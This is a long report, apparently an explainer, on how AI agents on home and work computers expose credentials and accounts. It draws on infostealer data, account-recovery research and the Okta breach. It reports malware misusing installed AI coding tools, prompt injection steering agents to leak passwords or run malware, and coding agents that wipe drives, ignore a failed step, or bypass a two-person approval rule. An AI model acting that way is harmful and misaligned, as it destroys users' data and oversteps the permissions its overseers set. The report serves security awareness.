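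The Nx malware also tried to use AI coding tools already installed on victims' computers to search for sensitive files. Wiz found that this led to stolen data in fewer than a quarter of cases, because some tools refused, some were badly configured and others searched only the folder they were working in. These tools date from mid-2025, so their failures are weak evidence about current agents.

GitGuardian found 33,185 different credentials in the data stolen in the Shai-Hulud 2.0 attack, and at least 3,760 still worked when it checked them. Its later report attributes the data to 6,943 machines, which is roughly one confirmed working credential for every two machines. Each working credential appeared in about eight places on average, because programs copy credentials into their own settings and records, so a person who deletes the one copy they remember may leave about seven others.

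According to GitGuardian's online summary and the accompanying chart, 44% of the machines held more than 10 credentials, but the text of its full report gives about 30%. Both figures probably count a shared credential once for each machine it was on, since 33,185 unique credentials across 6,943 machines would average fewer than five each.

GitGuardian overstates how well these numbers represent the typical developer's workstation. It estimates that 59% of the machines were build servers, and Wiz classified only 23% of infections as being on developers' machines. Build servers may hold more powerful credentials than laptops, or fewer of them, so the average for laptops could be higher or lower than the reported one.

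The number of working credentials, on the other hand, is almost certainly too low. Some owners had cancelled theirs before GitGuardian ran its check. Nor can anyone test a private key automatically, as they can a token, because the key doesn't identify the server that accepts it. SSH keys are therefore largely missing from the count of live credentials, and the omission may be large. GitGuardian's chief executive, Eric Fourrier, told SecurityBrief that private keys made up 38% of the different credentials on developers' laptops in a trial of a new product. The laptops held 150 credentials on average, and 40% of the credentials were in the folders and logs of AI tools. Fourrier was promoting the product, the average includes credentials that may no longer work, and companies that join such a trial may not be typical. Still, the trial examined actual laptops, and most of the Shai-Hulud machines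 weren't laptops.

A month after the outbreak, Wiz found that more than 95% of the leaked GitHub tokens no longer worked, but about half of the cloud credentials still did. In August 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on another worm that spread through npm. By September, Shai-Hulud was searching 469 locations for credentials, including the settings of AI tools, according to *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (The Hacker News, 2026).

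### People who do not program

Most people who have never programmed probably have no SSH key and no token like the one Crane stored. Their mail, chat and file-syncing apps keep tokens to stay logged in, but the studies of Nx and Shai-Hulud were not designed to count those. A person who connects a calendar to an online chatbot also creates a token, though the chatbot's provider usually keeps it on its own servers. For someone who uses an agent only to sort documents, the accounts open in the browser probably matter more.

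That changes when someone asks an agent to build something. A hairdresser who wants a booking page may have to create tokens for a hosting service and a payment company and paste them where the agent can use them. The hairdresser then has the same kinds of credentials as a developer but less experience judging them. Abdelwahab writes that many of Railway's customers now arrive through an agent, and that their experience varies much more than the company designed its service for. GitGuardian found that 54% of the developers active on GitHub in 2025 had made their first contribution there that year, though they weren't necessarily new to programming.

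Personal agents create the same exposure even when the user isn't programming. In early 2026, GitGuardian found more than 180 credentials in OpenClaw workspaces that users had made public. One was a token for Notion, a service for notes and documents. The person who stored it may have wanted help with only a few pages, but the token exposed a healthcare company's entire internal documentation.

Anyone who has followed instructions to paste a long string of characters into a program's settings has probably stored a token. They have no good reason to assume it can do only the job they made it for until they check with the service that issued it.

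## How access to one account opens others

Most online accounts have more than one way in. The owner usually signs in with a password or passkey, but a link sent by email, a code sent to a phone, or a Google or Apple login may also work. Each of these alternatives depends on another account or device, and anyone who controls it may be able to sign in too. An agent on a personal computer often starts with access to an open mailbox and an unlocked device, and many of the person's other accounts depend on one or both.

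### Recovery paths

A recovery path is any way to regain access to an account without its password. Websites need recovery paths because people forget passwords. Typically, the person clicks "Forgot password?", the site sends a link or code to the email address on file, and whoever has that link or code can choose a new password.

*A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (Mattukat and Lichter, 2026) classes one-time codes sent over a separate channel as a subsidiary login method, meaning one that usually supports a main method such as a password. Even so, a code that can reset the password gives as much access to the account as the password itself.

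For *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update*, Krause, Suray and colleagues (2025) created accounts on 111 highly ranked websites between September 2024 and February 2025, then changed and reset the passwords. Of the 96 sites that let a logged-in user change the password, 80 asked for the current one first. Resets were often less strict. Of the 109 sites that offered one, 51 logged the user in automatically during the process, and 45 sent no notice that the password had changed. An emailed notice may arrive in the same mailbox as the reset link, so it is of little use if someone else controls that mailbox.

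In *The 2FA Illusion*, Wang, Arora and Reiter (2025) tested 50 major websites from August to October 2024, including shops, social networks, airlines, hotels and financial services, and recorded what a person needs to log in or reset a password. Forty-nine of the sites allowed a login with a single factor. The password alone was enough at 48 of them, and access to the owner's email was enough at 44, without the password or the phone. A single mailbox usually serves dozens of accounts, so access to it can open many of them.

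Two-factor authentication reduced the power of the mailbox considerably. Thirty-three of the sites offered it, and with it turned on, email alone was enough at only six. But at 12 of the 33, one factor (an emailed code, a texted code or an authenticator app) could still open the account by itself. Wang and colleagues explain this in logical notation. Let X be access to the account, P the password and S a code sent by text message. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⇐ means that whatever is on the right is enough for whatever is on the left:

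X ⇐ P ∧ S and P ⇐ S, therefore X ⇐ S

A site may require both a password and a texted code to log in, but let users reset the password with only a texted code. Anyone who can read the owner's texts can then get into the account without knowing the password. The owner, who enters both at every login, may reasonably believe that a stranger would need both too.

An unlocked phone with working codes and passkeys was enough at 23 of the 33 sites, and the phone together with the owner's email was enough at all 33. An agent on a laptop does not have the phone. But some people also read their text messages on the laptop or keep their login codes in a password manager there, which gives the agent much of what the phone would.

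Fifty popular websites cannot represent the whole web, and some of them have probably changed their rules since 2024. Wang and colleagues also left out the extra checks that many sites make when a login looks unusual. Those checks would stop some strangers, but probably not an agent on the account owner's computer.

It is already standard to test agents with access to both a mailbox and passwords. *CredLeakBench* (2026) includes 1,024 scenarios in which an agent monitors an inbox and has access to a password vault, and most of them include a phishing email that the agent must resist. An agent that can read newsletters in an inbox can also read password-reset links for the user's other accounts.

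### Single sign-on

Single sign-on lets one account open others directly. Google, Apple and Facebook offer it to the public, and many employers run their own version. When someone chooses "Sign in with Google" on a recipe site, the site sends the browser to Google, which asks for a password only if the person isn't already logged in. Google then confirms to the recipe site who the person is, and the site logs them in.

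When a person signs in to a recipe site with Google, the site never receives the Google password and has no password of its own to leak, and the person has one fewer password to reuse. A well-protected Google account is also likely to be safer than 30 separate accounts with weak passwords. But anyone who can use the Google account can enter every site connected to it.

A login through single sign-on is harder to notice than a password reset. A reset stops the owner's old password from working, so the owner will probably discover it at the next login. Single sign-on doesn't change how the owner logs in. Even if the owner later logs out of Google everywhere, a site the agent entered through Google may stay logged in, because its session is separate from Google's.

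### The account access graph

In *User account access graphs* (2019), Hammann, Radomirović, Sasse and Basin introduced account access graphs, diagrams showing which devices, credentials and accounts give access to others. They argue in the abstract that examining each account in isolation cannot reveal the weaknesses these connections create.

The graph consists of vertices V, colors C and directed edges E, each of which has a color. A vertex stands for an account, a device or a credential, such as a password or a fingerprint. An edge from a password to a mailbox means that the password helps to open the mailbox. If several edges of the same color lead to a vertex, a person needs everything at the start of those edges to gain access. Edges of different colors represent alternative ways to gain access. A black edge means that the item at its start is enough by itself.

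Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022), in *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, use a graph to show how a phone gives access to a mail account. Edges of one color connect the locked phone and a fingerprint to the unlocked phone, and edges of another color connect the locked phone and a PIN to it, so unlocking requires the phone and either the fingerprint or the PIN. A black edge leads from the unlocked phone to an open session in the mail app. The graph shows this session separately from the full mail account because the mail service may ask for the password again before allowing changes to the security settings.

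An access set for a vertex is a collection of things that is enough to reach it, directly or through other vertices, but is no longer enough if any member is missing. A vertex can have several access sets of different sizes, and each vertex also counts as an access set for itself.

Hammann and colleagues use these sets to calculate how central a vertex is. For every vertex in the graph, they take each access set A that contains the vertex v and add one divided by the number of members in the set:

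score(v) = Σ 1/|A|

In one worked example, a participant can open their bank account only on their phone and only with the banking app's PIN, but can unlock the phone with either a fingerprint or a second PIN.

| Vertex reached | Access set that contains the bank PIN | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Bank PIN | Bank PIN | 1 |
| Bank account | Bank PIN, unlocked phone | 1/2 |
| Bank account | Bank PIN, locked phone, fingerprint | 1/3 |
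| Bank account | Bank PIN, locked phone, phone PIN | 1/3 |

The PIN's score is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 2 1/6. The 1 is for the PIN itself, since every vertex gets 1, and the other 1 1/6 is for its part in opening the bank account. Each way into the bank adds only a fraction because the PIN never works without the phone.

The number is useful mainly for ranking the vertices in one person's graph. It has no unit and is not a probability. In the same participant's graph, one social media account scores 3 because access to it alone is enough to reach three vertices: the account itself, its logged-in session and a second social media account. It therefore ranks above the bank PIN, although most people would worry more about the bank.

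The score ignores how much an account is worth, so a bank account and an abandoned forum account count the same. It also depends on the number of routes, not only on what they lead to. If the participant added face recognition to the phone, there would be one more way to the bank account and the PIN's score would gain another third, though the PIN would open nothing new. The score also doesn't measure how hard a vertex is to obtain. A high score is best read as a reason to check how well the owner has protected that vertex, which is how Hammann and colleagues use it.

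The original account access graph shows who has access at a single moment. It can't show how a password reset gives one person a new password and makes another person's stop working. In *Tactics for Account Access Graphs*, Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues extended the method to model how access changes as users or attackers add and remove credentials.

### Twenty people's accounts

In February and March 2020, Hammann and colleagues interviewed 20 people for 60 to 90 minutes each to map how their devices, passwords and accounts gave access to one another. The interviewer first asked about devices, screen locks, stored passwords, email accounts, recovery settings and single sign-on. Participants who were unsure could check their account settings. Software then drew the connections as a graph and searched it for "backdoors", which are accounts that a particular kind of attacker could enter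 through a recovery method but not through the normal login. Finally, the interviewer showed participants their own graph and discussed its weak points with them.

The graphs had between 30 and 59 vertices, and probably should have had more, because the interviewer did not try to list every account. A device was the most central vertex in 14 of the 20 graphs, and in eight of those it was the phone. Devices were central because they held saved passwords and open sessions. Each participant had between one and six open sessions in accounts, such as mailboxes, that could give access to other accounts.

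In the other six graphs, the most central vertex was usually a password. For one participant it was a fingerprint that unlocked a phone, a tablet and a laptop.

Seven participants had graphs with cycles, in which each account or device helps open the next until the chain returns to its start. In three cases, two mailboxes each served as the other's recovery address. This is a sensible precaution against forgetting a password, but it makes each mailbox only as safe as the weaker one. In two other cases, a password manager held the password for a cloud service, and the cloud service gave access to the password manager.

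One participant's graph had a similar cycle, but opening the password file also required a password, which was by far the most central vertex in the graph. The file was in cloud storage that several devices were permanently logged in to. Someone who reached the storage from one of those devices would have found an encrypted file, and most of the other accounts would have stayed closed.

The software found backdoors in many graphs because participants had set up account recovery by text message. That left their accounts open to anyone who could take over their phone number. Some had also set their phones to show incoming messages on the lock screen, so someone could read a recovery code without unlocking the phone. The software found no backdoors based on security questions. The few services that used them often asked for something else as well.

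Hammann and colleagues concluded that every participant had an incomplete view of their accounts and therefore underestimated the central ones. One was surprised by how much was connected to a single email account. Another realized on seeing the graph that "everything is almost accessible if they have your phone". A third worried about the bank but was fairly relaxed about email, because "there's nothing that I'm afraid they might read". This participant considered the messages in the mailbox but not the accounts someone could reset through it.

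Someone who has no secrets in their email may see little risk in letting an agent sort it, but the agent could also get into any account that can be recovered through that mailbox.

Some of the participants' doubts about security advice were justified. One asked what two-factor authentication changes for someone who is "logged in all the time". Hammann and colleagues present this as trouble seeing things from an attacker's viewpoint, which is right if the attacker is a stranger with a stolen password. But an agent using the participant's open sessions would not need to log in, so two-factor authentication at login would not stop it.

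The researchers inferred from the conversations that participants' views were incomplete. They did not ask participants to draw or predict their graphs beforehand, so nobody knows how much each person had left out or which links people forget most often. Some participants did think about connections, including one who reused passwords but made sure that accounts "connected to a lot of different things" had unique ones.

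The sample was small, and participants were 19 to 40 years old, with an average age of 25.5. Many were probably students, since the researchers recruited through posters on two campuses and an online research platform. Twelve said they were interested in information security, and four studied computer science. Participants were still surprised by their own setups, and people with less interest in the subject are unlikely to know theirs better. But older people may have different setups, with fewer accounts or more of them shared with a spouse. The interviews also took place before passkeys were common.

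Checking with one provider at a time would have shown these participants only some of the links between their accounts. Hammann and colleagues point out that Google's Security Checkup, for example, covers only accounts connected to Google. A shop account whose password can be reset through a Gmail address, but which has no other connection to Google, would normally be missing from it.

### Recovery settings at Google and Apple

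*Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security* (Büttner and Gruschka, 2024) reports a larger survey, covering the two companies whose accounts most often open others. In January 2023, 185 people recruited through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany, logged in to check their account settings and described them. Ninety-four described a Google account and 91 an Apple account.

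Büttner and Gruschka turned each set of answers into an account access graph and rated the account's security as low, medium or high. Passwords counted as low, texted codes and authenticator apps as medium, and physical security keys as high. An account that required several of these to log in got the rating of the strongest, while an account that offered a choice got the rating of the weakest, because an attacker needs only one.

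By this measure, most Google accounts rated low and most Apple accounts rated medium. Sixty-eight percent of the Google users had turned on multi-factor authentication, but about 80% had also registered a recovery email address, which could give an account a low rating even if its owner used a security key.

The comparison is weaker evidence against Google than it appears, because Büttner and Gruschka could not examine the recovery mailboxes and so rated all of them low. Many may have been well protected, possibly by another Google account with the same settings. The result does show that most of these Google accounts depended on a second mailbox for their safety.

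They also scored the opposite risk, that owners get locked out of their own accounts. The score estimates how many things a person would have to lose before that happens. An account that opens with a phone, or with a tablet and a remembered password together, scores 2, because the owner could lose any one of the three and still get in. Ten Google accounts and 17 Apple accounts scored 1, meaning that losing a single thing could lock the owner out. For all ten Google accounts and 16 of the Apple accounts, that thing was the owner's main phone.

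Büttner and Gruschka infer that access to these people's phones was enough to enter their accounts, but that doesn't always follow. One of the ten Google users needed both a phone and a remembered password. Losing the phone would have locked this person out, but a thief with only the phone could not have got in. Something adds to an agent's exposure only if it is sufficient for access, not merely necessary.

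Radomirović notes in *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* that some combinations of links between accounts have allowed takeovers, while the absence of others has cost people access to crucial accounts. One of the 20 interview participants had moved abroad, lost an old phone number and been locked out of two mailboxes for 30 days. Adding another recovery address is reasonable after such an experience, but it also gives anyone who controls that address a way into the account. The owner has less reason to remember the new link than the lockout.

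### A work password in a personal account

Five of the interview participants deliberately kept some accounts separate, such as work and private ones, often to reduce spam and notifications. One saved password can undo this separation, as happened at Okta in 2023.

Okta sells login and single sign-on services to other companies. An Okta employee had signed in to Chrome on a work laptop with a personal Google account. The username and password of a service account, a login intended for software, were then saved to that Google account. According to *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), the service account could view and update customers' support cases.

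Chrome can make passwords saved in a Google account available wherever the owner signs in with it. An Okta employee's personal Google account held the password to a service account for Okta's support system, so anyone with access to that Google account, or to a personal device signed in to it, could also reach the support system. Okta found this connection only when it investigated suspicious use of the service account. Neither a list of the employee's work accounts nor a list of their personal accounts would have shown the connection, because each would have left out one of the two accounts.

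An intruder had access to Okta's support system from September 28 to October 17, 2023, and opened files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1% of Okta's customers. Some of the files were recordings of browser activity that contained session tokens, which can work like session cookies. The intruder used these tokens to take over the Okta sessions of five customers. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that Okta widened its estimate on November 29, saying the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all users of the support system.

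1Password, one of Okta's customers, reported suspicious activity on September 29, and Okta first suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. Okta's investigators missed the downloads for 14 days because they were checking records of opened support cases, and the intruder had reached the files through a different page, which created a different kind of record. On October 13, another customer, BeyondTrust, gave Okta an IP address that the intruder had used. Okta used it to identify the service account on October 16 and disabled the account the next day.

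How the intruder obtained the password is less certain. Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, says the "most likely avenue" was a break-in to the employee's personal Google account or personal device. This is an inference, and it doesn't establish which of the two was breached. Okta later announced that an outside forensic firm had found no evidence of further malicious activity.

The Okta breach did not involve an AI agent. But if the employee's home computer was signed in to the same Google account, an agent on it could have had access to a password for Okta's support system, even if the employee had never worked on that computer. Someone deciding whether to allow an agent on a home computer is unlikely to think of asking their employer.

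Okta has since configured Chrome on its laptops so that employees cannot sign in with a personal Google profile. This prevents Chrome from creating new links between work laptops and personal Google accounts, even if employees don't know that such links exist.

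## What infostealer data show about ordinary computers

Hammann and colleagues mapped the accounts of only 20 people, but criminals gather related information from millions of computers. They use infostealers, malware that copies credentials and other data and sends them to its operator. A stealer log is the data from one infected computer. Criminals sell or give away so many logs that security companies can count their contents, and police sometimes seize more.

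An infostealer typically runs with the user's own rights, because the user started it. It can read most of what an agent or any other program under the same account could read. A log therefore shows only the part of the account's exposure that criminals want. Some infostealers trick the victim into typing the computer's password or defeat protections such as Chrome's encryption of cookies, so a log may include a few things that an ordinary program could not have read.

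### What a log contains

Most of the data in an infostealer log comes from the browser. This data includes saved passwords, open sessions and the details the browser fills into forms, according to Flare's *2026 State of Enterprise Infostealer Identity Exposure* (2026). Flare sells a service that monitors criminal markets for its customers' data. The Dutch police notice *Operation Endgame* adds cryptocurrency wallets and information about the computer. Microsoft also lists cloud credentials and developers' access keys among the data targeted in recent attacks on Macs. The logs examined in Ruellan's *Tracking What Works* (2026) included browsing history, a list of the files on the computer and a screenshot from the moment of infection.

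A list of files contains much less information than the files. An infostealer log may include only an address, a password and a session cookie for an account with twenty years of mail, but anyone who can use these can read the mail. An agent on the same computer could often open the mail and the documents directly.

### How many credentials a computer holds

Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives the largest recent count, with 7.4 million infected devices and 1.7 billion stolen credentials from January to June 2026. Flashpoint, which sells information about criminal activity, monitors more than 30 kinds of infostealer and the markets and Telegram channels where criminals trade logs. The number of infected devices was 27% higher than in the previous six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealers Harvest 1.7 Billion Credentials in Six Months* (2026).

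Dividing the credentials by the devices gives an average of about 230 per device. Other companies' averages are much lower. Recorded Future's *2025 Identity Threat Landscape Report* gives 87 for 2025. SpyCloud's *2026 annual identity exposure report* counts 642.4 million credentials from 13.2 million infections in 2025, or about 50 per infection.

One likely reason is that the companies count different things. Flashpoint's *Identity Is the New Attack Surface* reports 3.3 billion items from 11.1 million devices in 2025, counting session cookies, cloud tokens and "other forms of identity data" as well as passwords. If Flashpoint counted the same way in 2026, its figure of 230 per computer also includes more than passwords.

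Duplicates can also inflate the average number of credentials per device. Criminals recycle old logs, and Flare writes that its collection surely contains some. If a company counts whole logs twice, it adds both devices and credentials, so the average need not change. But the average rises if the company recognizes the device and still counts its passwords again, or if it counts the same password from two browsers on one device. It also rises if criminals resell the fullest logs most often, which is plausible because those logs are worth more.

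### The StealC seizures

In June 2026, police obtained a sample that had not passed through the resale market. They took it from servers belonging to users of StealC, an infostealer that its makers supply to other criminals for a fee. This was part of Operation Endgame, an international campaign begun in 2024 against such criminal services.

Between June 15 and 19, private companies and police from six countries acted against StealC and two other kinds of malware. They disrupted 326 servers and 142 domains, according to the *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026) from Shadowserver, a nonprofit that warns the owners of infected machines. Microsoft identified more than 18,000 victims' computers and cut off the criminals' control of them, according to The Hacker News' *Amadey and StealC Malware* (2026).

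The Dutch police found more than 24 million credentials from 384,000 computers, or about 63 per computer. Shadowserver analyzed data from the same police force on what appear to be the same computers and counted 29.5 million theft events (77 per computer) but only 9.9 million different login names (26 per computer). The count of theft events probably includes repeated thefts of the same credential, while the count of login names understates the number of accounts because many people use one email address to log in to dozens of sites. The number of computers also depends on the method, since Shadowserver found 384,781 hardware identifiers but only 352,906 computer names.

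StealC came back within months under a new name, as Ahmed (2026) reported that October in *StealC Malware Returns as Stadia RAT After Operation Endgame Takedown*. In November, police dismantled more than 100 servers of the rebuilt network. A wider operation that week, which also covered two other kinds of malware, uncovered about 6.4 million credentials from more than 40,000 victims, Martin (2026) writes in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*. Police made no arrests. Ransomware gangs use such malware to get into corporate networks, as Otto (2026) explains in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*.

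| Source | Period or date | What the average is based on | Credentials per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashpoint | January–June 2026 | 1.7 billion credentials, 7.4 million devices | 230 |
| Martin | November 2026 | 6.4 million credentials, more than 40,000 victims | up to 160 |
| Recorded Future | 2025 | The company's own average | 87 |
| Politie | June 2026 | 24 million credentials, 384,000 computers | 63 |
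| SpyCloud | 2025 | 642.4 million credentials, 13.2 million infections | about 50 |

The evidence supports an average between 50 and 160 saved passwords per infected computer better than it supports 230. A few people with thousands of saved passwords can raise the average, so the typical infected computer probably holds fewer, though it could easily still hold several dozen.

### Open sessions and work logins

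Many logs contain open sessions as well as passwords. Recorded Future found 276 million credentials accompanied by session cookies in 2025, 31% of all the credentials it had collected from malware. The number grew by 30% between the first and second halves of the year.

Recorded Future calls these cookies active, but it is unclear how many still worked. Flare, which collects the same kind of data, says it cannot determine how many of its credentials and sessions remain valid. Raw cookie counts are even less informative. SpyCloud collected 8.6 billion cookies from the 13.2 million infections in its data, or about 650 per infection. Hardly anyone is logged in to 650 websites, so most of these cookies presumably store preferences or help advertisers recognize a browser.

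The best figures on work accounts come from Flare (2026), which searched 18.7 million logs from 2025 for logins to workplace single sign-on services such as Microsoft Entra ID and Okta. The share of logs with such a login rose from about 6% in early 2024 to nearly 14% in late 2025. From January to November 2025, the share averaged 11%, or 2.05 million logs.

Flare suggests that this rise may reflect more companies using single sign-on, which would put such logins on more machines. It doesn't necessarily mean that criminals infected more work computers. The total number of logs fell by about 20% from 2024 to 2025, but Flare's count for 2025 stops at the end of November. The average number of logs per month fell by about 14%.

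Flare's 11% is probably too low to measure access to work systems. Flare left out services such as Google Workspace because companies and consumers use the same login pages. More than half of the 2.05 million logs contained a session cookie for one of these services, though Flare warns that it can't reliably tell work cookies from personal ones.

Flare also warned that one in five infections could expose work credentials by the third quarter of 2026. It based this mainly on a jump to 16% in the first 17 days of December 2025, which is a short period for such a forecast.

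Many infected machines belong to employees rather than their employers. Recorded Future writes that most infections occur on personal devices used to access company systems, and describes a car parts distributor whose security tools could not detect a theft from an employee's personal device. "Most" is hard to reconcile with Flare's 11%, unless Recorded Future means most infections that affect companies. But Shadowserver's data also suggest personal use, since the email addresses in the StealC logs came mainly from large public mail services.

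If other home computers resemble these, a sizable minority of people who run an agent at home also give it a way into their employer's systems. An Okta employee created such a link without the company noticing.

### How the malware got onto the computers

The figures describe people who installed malware, who may differ from the general public. Ruellan, a researcher at Flare, studied what had persuaded them to install it, using 53,896 anonymized logs from June to August 2025, almost all dated before July 25. A language model analyzed each log and wrote a short description of what the victim had downloaded, such as a cracked version of Photoshop. Ruellan then trained a second model on 27,500 hand-labeled descriptions to identify the product, and it was right about 93% of the time.

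The downloads referred to 9,309 products and brands, but ten of these accounted for 34% of the infections. Five were games, which accounted for 7,398 infections and included Grand Theft Auto, Roblox and Fortnite. Criminals typically offered players a cheat or an add-on. The other five were software brands, with 11,098 infections. The most common, at 3,049, was KMS, a name associated with tools that activate Microsoft products without a license.

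The victims ran the malware themselves, often after following instructions to turn off their security software. Ruellan describes the user as "an active participant in their own infection". Even when security software is on, it does not always prevent infection. SpyCloud found that 40% of infections in 2025 were on devices with antivirus or similar protection.

The sample therefore overrepresents people who look for pirated software and game cheats. Many are probably young, and most seem to use Windows at home. They may have fewer work accounts than the average AI agent user, and they take more risks with downloads.

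A person's caution about downloads is a poor guide to how much their computer holds, though. Browsers offer to save passwords for everyone, so someone who would never install a cheat may have just as many saved. A log may also include the accounts of people who downloaded nothing. If a child installs a Roblox cheat under a computer login the whole family shares, the parents' saved passwords are exposed too.

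Atomic Stealer, the leading Mac infostealer for most of 2025, produced only about 8,000 of Flare's logs. Roughly one in six of these contained a workplace login, compared with about one in ten for the most common infostealers. Flare attributes the difference to Macs being relatively common in companies and rare among gamers. People who run agents on a work laptop are probably more like these Mac users than like Roblox players, so the share of all logs with a workplace login may understate their access to work systems.

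Ruellan's detailed analysis also covers only the top ten brands, so it doesn't explain the other 35,400 infections, which involved about 9,300 less common brands. The method relies heavily on screenshots, so it probably works best when they show the fake installer.

In other cases, some victims were not looking for anything illicit. Microsoft describes criminals who advertised fake Mac apps through Google, distributed a fake PDF editor, and sent malware to the contacts of people whose WhatsApp accounts they had hijacked. Atomic Stealer spread through fake installers for AI tools. The Disney employee whose passwords a hacker published in 2024 had also downloaded what he thought was an AI program.

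### Old passwords that still worked

A stolen password can remain useful for years. In 2024, a criminal group used passwords from old infostealer infections to enter companies' accounts at Snowflake, a cloud database provider, without breaking into Snowflake itself. According to ETDA, a Thai government agency that catalogs hacking groups, the security firm Mandiant traced every incident it investigated to customers' stolen credentials.

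Infostealers had already taken most of the credentials used against Snowflake customers in earlier, unrelated infections, according to TechRepublic's *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion*. Some of the credentials dated back to November 2020 and still worked, so their owners had not changed them in more than three years. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Snowflake and Mandiant notified about 165 customers who might have been affected.

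Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's technology chief, told Computer Weekly that three weaknesses had combined: infostealers had taken the credentials, often from personal computers; the accounts did not use multi-factor authentication; and the customers had not restricted logins to approved network addresses. A second factor would probably have stopped many of these logins, because the intruders were using passwords, whereas the CircleCI intruder used a session that was already open.

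By the end of November 2024, police had arrested a Canadian suspect, and US prosecutors had charged hackers with extorting $2.5 million from three victims. The owner of the infected home computer might have thought the infection was long over, and the companies whose data the group took may never have known the computer existed.

The Snowflake case doesn't show how many old passwords still work, because only the successful logins came to light. IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) found that infostealers had exposed more than 300,000 ChatGPT credentials that criminals offered for sale in 2025, and that none of those posted were still valid. Many matched infections and leaks from 2024 or earlier. An old log may therefore be useless, or it may still give an attacker access to a company's database, depending on what the owners and the services have changed since.

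Companies that sell monitoring also have a reason to stress stolen credentials. Recorded Future, for example, calls credential theft the dominant way into businesses. But TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* (2026) reports Verizon's finding that intruders got in through stolen credentials in 13% of breaches and through software flaws in 31%. Verizon's figures are about how intruders get into companies, so they don't change what the logs show about the computers.

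### How far the comparison with an agent holds

Suppose an infostealer on a home computer collected 60 passwords, an open mail session and a work login. If the owner had run a legitimate agent under the same account without a sandbox, it could have accessed most of these too, along with documents and messages the malware didn't take. A sandbox, or a Mac's limits on which folders an app may open, would have reduced what the agent could access. Some infostealers also defeat the browser's encryption, which a legitimate agent would not be expected to do.

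Infostealer logs help to estimate how much a user could lose to an agent, but they provide almost no evidence of how likely a loss is. An infostealer tries to steal every time it runs, and each log in these collections records a theft that succeeded. Users install an agent to do useful work, and it may run for years without disclosing a password.

An infostealer sends data to criminals, who may sell them to many others. Of the stolen credentials Recorded Future collected, it found 36% within 24 hours of the theft and 53% within a week. By contrast, an agent usually sends what it reads to the company that runs its AI model. If it opens a file containing a password, the password may leave the computer and remain in a transcript, but the company has customers and legal obligations and doesn't offer the transcript for sale. This difference disappears if an attacker uses prompt injection to make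 the agent send the password elsewhere.

Most infostealers copy data that buyers later use for fraud, and by then two-factor authentication or an expired cookie may stop them. An agent can act immediately in the user's session. A count of the passwords in infostealer logs therefore understates the exposure in one respect, because it leaves out what a program could do with the accounts while it is still on the computer.

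Criminals may be narrowing this gap. Flashpoint reports that they now connect AI agents directly to supplies of stolen logs, and that these agents test logins and sessions across thousands of services without constant supervision. Flashpoint also reports 22 million AI-related posts on criminal forums and channels, but that figure measures how much criminals discuss AI, not how often such attacks succeed.

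Stolen data stays in circulation after the user removes the malware. The Dutch police therefore tell victims to assume that criminals have access to every account ever logged in to on the infected device, and to change the login details for all of them.

Someone about to install an agent could draw up the same list of accounts as an infostealer victim, without having to treat them as stolen. Some would be accounts the agent could not open directly, because the user had logged out and saved no password, but the agent might still reset those passwords through an open mailbox. Infostealer victims have a reason to make the list when the police or a service notifies them. Someone who installs a genuine agent gets no such notice, and the antivirus program has no malware to report.

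## Damage an agent does by acting

An infostealer harms people by copying their data for someone else. An agent can do damage even if nothing leaves the computer, by deleting files, spending money or changing a setting the user relied on. Many of the reported accidents began with a routine request, such as making a backup or clearing out temporary files.

### How an ordinary task turns destructive

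A person who deletes a folder on screen sees its name and can look inside first. A coding agent usually writes a command that contains the folder's address as text, and the computer deletes whatever that address refers to. If the address is slightly wrong, the command may still run but delete something much larger.

In November 2025, Google's coding agent Antigravity tried to clear temporary files from a photographer's project folder. The folder's address contained spaces but lacked the quotation marks it needed, so Windows read only the beginning of it. That part referred to the whole drive, and the photographer lost everything on it. Adversa AI, which sells security software for agents, includes this case in *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data*, which covers June 2025 to July 2026. Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developer's hard drive*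 (2026) describes a similar accident, in which a script written by OpenAI's Codex to remove temporary folders emptied a drive that also held project files. The only evidence for this second accident is a Reddit post.

An agent can also be wrong about what is on the disk. When a user asked Google's Gemini CLI to reorganize a folder, it failed to create the new folder but carried on as if it had succeeded and tried to move the files there. Windows gave each file the missing folder's name, so each file overwrote the previous one and only the last survived. Adversa AI points out that the agent never checked whether the files had arrived.

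Some folders contain links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. A program that follows such a link while deleting files in a project can also delete files outside it.

Clean-up is also risky because an agent may delete files it did not create. Agents create many temporary files and copies, and users reasonably want them gone afterward. An agent that keeps a list of what it created can delete only those items, but if it deletes a whole folder, it also removes anything that was there before. One user's forum post, *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, describes an agent that issued further deletions in case it had not fully cleared a folder of generated files, and emptied the user's drive. Another, *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, describes the loss of part of the user's personal directory.

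Sometimes an agent does damage because its plan is bad, even though its commands work as intended. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly tried to fix a live cloud service by deleting and recreating it, and customers in one region of China lost a cost-tracking tool for about 13 hours. Adversa AI, citing the Financial Times, writes that Kiro had inherited an engineer's unusually broad permissions and so bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the outage. Amazon may well be right, but its explanation supports the concern about inherited permissions.

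None of these accidents involved an attacker, but Fadilpašić reported in October 2026 that a planted file could steer coding agents into harmful actions (*AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*).

### Three losses in August and September 2026

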